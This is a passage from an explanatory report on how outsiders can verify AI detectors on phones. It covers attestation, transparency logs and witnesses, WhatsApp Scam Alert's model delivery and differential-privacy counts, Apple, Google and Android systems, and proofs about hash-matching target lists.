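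Illegal source material limits inspection more firmly. Nobody can publish the pictures behind a list of child abuse images, and a readable list of hashes would help offenders. That justifies restricting both to authorised organisations, but not withholding the hash function if it was trained without illegal pictures, as Apple said NeuralHash was. It is harder to decide whether to release a classifier trained on such pictures, because people can sometimes recover traces of them from its weights.

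Trade secrets deserve some protection too, since training a good model is expensive and a rival could copy the weights. But researchers mostly need to run a model, keep old versions and publish what they find, and a vendor could allow this while forbidding anyone to reuse the weights in a product. Researchers could then measure error rates and detect broad changes, but they would probably miss a function aimed at one person whose identity they didn't know.

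How much access users and researchers should have depends on what the detector can do to people. A filter that only blurs pictures can stay fairly secret without much harm, because the phone's owner sees its mistakes. A detector that reports people, or that they cannot legally turn off, needs outside testing much more, and anyone wrongly reported would have a strong claim to know how often that happens.

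## Attestation and public logs of updates

A researcher who has tested a detector thoroughly still doesn't know whether other people's phones run the same one. Someone whose phone sends data to a vendor's server can't see what the server does with it. Vendors have begun to offer technical evidence on both points. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. A transparency log is a public record of released software. Its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove them unnoticed.

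Scam Alert, a WhatsApp feature that Meta announced in August 2026, uses both attestation and public logs of updates. It is one of the most complete attempts so far to apply them to an AI model on people's phones.

### How attestation works

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* describes attestation in an older service, which summarises WhatsApp messages on Meta's servers. The servers handle the messages inside trusted execution environments, which are meant to keep them secret even from Meta. Before a phone sends any messages, it checks the server as follows:

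1. When the server starts, its AMD processor measures the core software, which means computing a cryptographic hash of it. That software then checks the hashes of whatever it loads next.
2. The phone sends the server a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs a report with a private key specific to that chip. The report contains the measurement and ties it to the phone's random number and to an encryption key that the protected software has just created.
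4. The phone verifies the signature through a chain of certificates that ends in an AMD key built into the WhatsApp app.
5. The phone compares the measurement with the value it expects. If everything agrees, it opens an encrypted connection that only the measured software can read. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The random number stops an attacker from saving a valid report and presenting it again later. Meta's first version left the number out, according to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits' account of its security audit before launch. An attacker who had broken into a protected machine once could have kept using its old report to deceive phones.

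The audit also found that the server loaded some configuration files after the processor had taken its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run hostile code, and phones would still have received a correct report. Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, but did not fix the other eight, which were minor. Attestation therefore covers only what the processor measures, and even an experienced company can easily leave something out.

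The phone also needs an expected measurement to compare with the server's. WhatsApp accepts any measurement that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has recently signed and recorded in a log. If Meta instead built one value into the app, it would have to release a new version every time it changed the server software.

### How a transparency log works

The simplest log is a numbered list of hashes. A phone could download the list and look for the hash of its own software, but a million hashes of 32 bytes each take up 32 megabytes. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the phone do this check with much less data.

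Suppose a log has eight entries with hashes *h1* to *h8*. The operator joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new hashes: *h12*, *h34*, *h56* and *h78*. Hashing those in pairs gives *h1234* and *h5678*, and hashing these two together gives a single root hash. Changing any entry would change the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies *h4*, *h12* and *h5678*, and the phone computes:

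*root = H( H( h12, H(h3, h4) ), h5678 )*

If the result equals the root that the operator has signed, entry 3 is in the log. The three supplied hashes are called an inclusion proof. Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a proof for one entry in a log of a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. In a log of a billion, it would need about 30 hashes.

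The operator can also produce a consistency proof, which shows that today's tree contains every entry of an earlier tree, in the same order. Anyone who kept last month's root can use the proof to check that the operator has not removed or altered any entries since then.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can get around both proofs by keeping two trees, which is called a split view. Suppose a vendor wants to send Alice a special model. The operator gives her phone the root of a tree that includes the special model, with a valid inclusion proof, and gives everyone else the root of a tree without it. Alice's phone accepts the model, and researchers find nothing odd in the public log. The operator then has to keep Alice's phone from ever seeing the public tree, because no consistency proof can connect the two.

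Alice could expose the fraud by comparing her root with other people's, but few users would think to do this, so witnesses do it for them. A witness is an independent organisation that remembers the last root it accepted, demands a consistency proof before accepting a newer one, and never signs two different roots for the same log size. Phones reject any root that too few witnesses have signed. In tests for *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, more than 8,000 witnesses jointly signed a statement in under two seconds.

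How much protection witnesses give depends on how many signatures a phone requires. Suppose there are *n* witnesses, the phone requires *t* signatures, and *f* witnesses are dishonest. For a split view, the operator needs *t* signatures on each of two roots. Honest witnesses sign one root and dishonest ones may sign both, so at most *n + f* signatures are available. The operator can succeed only if:

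*2t ≤ n + f, which means f ≥ 2t − n*

If there are five witnesses and a phone requires three signatures, the operator needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting roots signed. The dishonest witness signs both, and the operator shows one root to two of the honest witnesses and the other root to the remaining two. If the phone requires four signatures, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but phones could not accept updates while two witnesses were offline.

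### How Scam Alert's model reaches a phone

Scam Alert is optional and checks messages from people who are not in the user's contacts. When someone turns it on, WhatsApp downloads a small classifier that Meta trained on patterns in user-reported scam conversations. Pogorelec (2026), in *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts*, explains that a warning pauses the chat and shows the recipient where the sender is messaging from and which groups they share. The sender doesn't see the warning. The recipient can block the sender, report them or mark the chat as trusted. Recipients who mark the chat as trusted can then choose to send WhatsApp the last five messages they received.

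The feature left its test phase on 8 December 2026. *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning* (Starks, 2026) describes it as fully rolled out that day, but Pogorelec reports a gradual release that starts in countries where English is widely spoken, with more languages in 2027.

Meta delivers the model separately from the app so it can respond to new scams without making everyone upgrade WhatsApp. The same arrangement lets Google replace Gemini Nano in Chrome without users noticing. Meta describes steps meant to stop anyone from using separate delivery to send one person a different model from everyone else's.

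Before releasing any model, including an experimental one, Meta hashes the weights and other files and lists the hashes in a manifest, a short document that also gives the version and time. Meta sends a hash of the manifest to Cloudflare, which signs it with a private key that Meta does not hold. The signed hash then goes into a public log.

The phone requests a model through a relay that another company runs. The relay receives the phone's network address but cannot read the request, while Meta's server can read the request but receives only the relay's address. An anonymous credential in the request proves that it comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user. The phone also randomises the timing of its requests. If all this works, the server cannot pick out one user's request and answer it differently.

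Such anonymity is easy to undermine. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier audit of Private Processing by the security firm NCC Group, which found that Meta was supplying the key that phones used to encrypt requests sent through the relay. Meta could have given one person a distinctive key and used it to recognise their requests. Meta corrected this, and the auditors stressed that phones must get the key from a party other than Meta.

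Once the phone has the manifest, it checks Cloudflare's signature, looks for the manifest's hash in the log and makes sure the entry is current. It then compares the hash of every downloaded file with the manifest. If any check fails, WhatsApp refuses to load the model.

Meta also wants to try new models on small groups first, which could provide cover for a targeted update. In Scam Alert, the server sends every phone the same kind of menu of available models, and the phone assigns itself to a test group using a random number it generates. Groups have a minimum size, and Meta can enlarge a group but not shrink it or change its properties after publication. If Meta wanted Alice to receive a model meant for 1% of phones, it would have a 1% chance of reaching her, and about 1% of other users would receive the model too.

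### How much the log depends on Cloudflare

Meta calls Scam Alert's log an append-only ledger, but its August description does not specify whether the log uses a hash tree (also called a Merkle tree). Private Processing also relies on Cloudflare, and Meta acknowledges in a footnote to its technical paper that this system's log is "not a Merkle-tree-based transparency ledger". Bakos Lang and colleagues had noticed this and objected that some of Meta's documents still used the term "inclusion proof".

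The web address that Meta gives for checking Scam Alert's log has the format used by a Cloudflare auditing service. Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor* says that each entry in such a log contains a hash and a number one higher than the last entry's, and that Cloudflare signs both together with the time. Cloudflare rejects a hash that is already in the log. Anyone can read the entries, but only the log's owner can add one. Cloudflare built the service for WhatsApp's directory of encryption keys, where it also checks proofs that each version of the directory follows correctly from the one before. For other logs, those proofs are optional.

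A plain list would be a minor weakness here. If Meta released 100 models, their hashes would take up only 3.2 kilobytes, so anyone could copy the whole list without needing a tree. A split view, in which different people are shown different entries, is the bigger worry because Meta's description mentions no witness other than Cloudflare. If Cloudflare signed two different hashes under the same entry number and showed one of them only to Alice, the two signatures would prove what it had done, but someone would have to obtain both and compare them.

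Scam Alert's protection against targeting therefore depends on Cloudflare refusing to help Meta deceive a user. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that the outside companies in Private Processing have contracts with Meta and not with WhatsApp's users, so they are restrained mainly by the damage to their reputations if anyone found out. The same is presumably true of Scam Alert. Requiring Cloudflare's signature is still a real improvement on an ordinary update, which a vendor can release without anyone else's cooperation. It would help less against a government with power over both companies, such as the US government, since both are American.

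### Counts and differential privacy

Meta wants to know how often Scam Alert gives warnings and how people respond. If many users marked flagged chats as trusted, that would suggest false alarms. The phone turns these events into counts, such as the number of warnings in a day. Before sending the counts to a trusted execution environment, it uses attestation to check that the software there is in a public log. It then sends them through a relay, at a random time and without a device identifier. The software merges the counts from many phones, suppresses results from groups that are too small, adds random noise and gives WhatsApp only the approximate totals.

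A minimum group size would not be enough alone. If Meta learned the exact total for 1,000 phones and then for the same 1,000 plus Alice's, it could subtract one from the other and get her count. Differential privacy deals with this by limiting how much any one person can affect what is published. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for any two sets of data *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's contribution, and for any set of possible results *S*:

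*P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ*

ε limits how much more likely Alice's data can make any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, her data can make a result at most about 11% more likely, so seeing the result reveals very little about her. If ε is 5, her data can make a result up to about 148 times as likely, so the guarantee is much weaker.

If each person can add at most one warning to a daily total, a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 warnings when ε is 0.1. An error of 10 hardly matters in a total of 50,000, but it is enough to hide whether a particular person received a warning. Repeated releases weaken the protection because their ε values add up. Thirty daily totals at 0.1 each give an overall ε of 3, which means one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of up to about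 20. Meta says it limits the number and timing of releases for this reason.

Meta gives no values for ε, δ or the minimum group size in its August description, so outsiders cannot judge from it how strong the guarantee is. Meta promises to show users these settings in the app. WhatsApp also does not send counts if the settings fall below a standard written into the app.

Meta lists "no automatic reporting" among its design principles and says that even the fact of a detection reaches its servers only if the user reports it. That claim is too strong if taken literally, because phones send encrypted counts of warnings without asking the user each time. But the counts contain no message text, and if the protections work, Meta cannot read any one phone's counts.

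Google has a similar system. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* reports that outsiders can inspect all the server software that affects privacy, and that the source code is available. Meta has promised to publish its server image, the source code of the parts relevant to privacy, and a detailed paper. Google acknowledges that its guarantees hold only if the processors' trusted execution environments work correctly, and the same is true of Meta's.

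### Who can examine Scam Alert's model

Meta writes that it publishes the weights so that independent researchers can verify that the model looks only for scams. However, its description does not include a public download page. Meta says that experienced AI researchers "receive the model weights" through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. An earlier version of Meta's bounty rules allowed testing of Private Processing by invitation only. Pogorelec reports that security researchers can obtain Scam Alert's models but does not say whether they need Meta's approval.

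The hashes are therefore open to everyone, but it is unconfirmed whether the weights are also available without restriction. Anyone with the feature has a copy of the model on their phone, and a researcher who managed to extract it could use the log to prove that it was the genuine file. Without that proof, a vendor could dismiss an embarrassing finding by saying that the researcher had tested the wrong model.

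Before the test phase began, Meta gave some researchers an early version of the app to confirm that no messages left the phone, and gave others the weights. By early December 2026, neither Meta nor the researchers appeared to have published the findings. The two published audits, by NCC Group and Trail of Bits, cover Private Processing, not Scam Alert. They are good evidence that Meta lets outsiders look for serious faults and fixes most of them, but they don't show what the scam classifier detects.

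Users can do a little checking themselves if they turn on WhatsApp's record of Scam Alert's activity and then request it through the account settings. The record lists the version of the model, whether the model flagged a message and whether WhatsApp displayed a warning. Recording the last two separately is a good idea because users could see if the model had flagged a message without a warning appearing. But anyone else with access to the phone could also find the record.

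### Apple's and Google's other systems

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple records the measurement of every production release of the server software in a transparency log and promises to publish the software itself within 90 days. A device encrypts its request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Since October 2024, Apple has let anyone with a suitable Mac run the server software in a research environment, and it has released the source code for some important parts.

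Apple's Private Cloud Compute is more open than Meta's Private Processing, which keeps its models and their hidden instructions private. But Apple's research environment uses demonstration models, so it is better for checking how the servers handle people's data than what the production models will refuse or leave out. Private Cloud Compute's guarantees also don't cover the models and blocklists on the iPhone, because they apply only to servers.

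Google's logs cover software on the device. Google has logged the system software of its Pixel phones since the Pixel 6, released in 2021. With developer tools, owners can compute the fingerprint of the system on their phone and check that it is in the log. Google has since started a public ledger for Android apps. A targeted version of a logged app would be missing from the ledger, even if it carried Google's signature. But an app's entry does not identify a model that the app downloads later. Google would have to log the model too, as Meta does.

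Phones can also protect data by isolating it. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduced AISeal, which Google announced on 7 October. AISeal creates a virtual machine that the phone's hardware separates from the rest of Android. The virtual machine can hold an assistant's index of someone's emails, messages and calendar, and is designed to protect it even if an attacker takes over the operating system. Google plans to let language models run there later. An assistant could then work out an answer inside the virtual machine and release only the answer.

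AISeal addresses the risk Chung and Badhe described, that a system-wide assistant gathers a lot of private material in one place. But an outsider can't determine from isolation alone which model is running or whether its answers are slanted. Isolation could also make inspection harder, because an environment that keeps out a compromised operating system may also keep out a researcher who controls the operating system.

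### Proofs about a target list

Logging a secret target list proves only that everyone has the same list. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), by Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, addresses the harder problem of checking what is on it. The paper presents three additions to systems like the one Apple proposed in 2021.

The first addition lets outside groups certify that they approved the whole list, without revealing the hashes to users, so a company could not secretly add an entry of its own. Apple had promised an audit on its premises, but the public could check this certificate. The second addition lets the company prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. A newspaper could ask for such a proof about a photo of a protest. The third ensures that users eventually learn of false matches among their own photos, which Apple's plan would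 have hidden.

These proofs would address much of the worry that a government might pressure a single vendor, but they depend on the approving groups' judgement and independence. If the groups approve a bad entry, the certificate will still be valid. A proof that a picture is absent helps only if someone thinks to ask about that picture. The proofs also don't rule out a hash function with a hidden second purpose. The work is a research design, and vendors would have to build it into a scanner before users could benefit.

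The table compares what each system would let an outsider verify, assuming that it works as described.

| System | Same model for all | Known model | Acceptable behaviour | Approved list | Limited reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam Alert | Yes, apart from logged test versions, if Cloudflare is honest | Yes, by its hash | Only through tests by people with the weights | Has no separate list | Largely, once Meta publishes the server code |
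| Private Cloud Compute | Covers server software, not models on the device | Server software, yes | Data handling, yes; the models' answers, no | No | Yes, for data sent to these servers |
| Pixel and Android logs | Logged system software and apps only | Only if the model is part of a logged release | No | No | No |
| AISeal's isolation alone | No | No | No | No | Restricts what leaves the vault, but does not prove it to outsiders |
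| Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer's proofs | No | No | In part, by revealing false matches later | Yes | No |

### What these checks leave out

None of these systems lets an outsider fully verify that a model behaves acceptably, because a hash identifies a model without showing what it does. If Meta trained the next version of Scam Alert to flag messages about a strike, it could log the hash, get Cloudflare's signature and send the model to everyone, and all the checks would pass. Researchers might discover the change by testing the model, though they could miss a narrow hidden purpose. The log would help afterwards, because Meta could not deny having released that file.

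Another gap is that Meta writes the app that checks the model. A new version of WhatsApp could skip the check, display a false activity record or send messages elsewhere. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that the app's source code is not public. Meta regards the code as publicly available because anyone can reverse-engineer the finished program, but the auditors warn that verifying its behaviour that way would require "significant proactive analysis". They recommend open source code and reproducible builds, which let an outsider compile the published code and get exactly the program the vendor distributes. A log that covered WhatsApp itself would at least make it harder to give one person a different version of the app.

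Trusted execution environments depend on hardware protections that researchers have broken. Such a break would affect Scam Alert's counts more than its detection, which happens on the phone. An attacker who broke into the protected machines might learn how many warnings some phones had displayed, but would find no messages there.

A public log can protect users even if few of them look at it. Suppose a vendor without a log sends a special model to 1,000 people, and one user in 10,000 saves model files and compares them with other people's. There is about a 10% chance that the 1,000 include such a user. If every phone refuses models that aren't in a public log, the special model needs an entry there, and a single person monitoring the log from anywhere can find it. But that person would see only an unfamiliar hash among Meta's ordinary releases and experiments, so someone would still have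 to obtain the model and test it. If nobody monitors the log, it protects people only to the extent that the vendor fears someone might.

### Attestation against the owner

In Private Processing and Private Cloud Compute, a person's phone checks a company's server, but companies can also use attestation to check a person's phone. Google's Play Integrity service lets an Android app check whether it is running on a certified device with unmodified software. Banks use such checks to keep out malware and fraud, but the checks can also shut out an owner who has chosen to install a different operating system, perhaps for better privacy. In 2023 Google engineers proposed a similar check for websites, called Web Environment Integrity. Critics objected that sites could use it to block browsers they didn't approve of, and Google dropped the proposal that November.

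Attestation could also make a detector compulsory. A messaging service or a law might require each phone to attest that an approved scanner is running before it can send anything. In 2024, Matthew Green warned of something similar, that services might refuse to carry data without proof of a scan. No vendor is known to do this, but phones already have most of the necessary parts. An owner who removed the scanner would fail the check and lose the service, and so might a researcher who had modified a phone to find out what the scanner was looking for.
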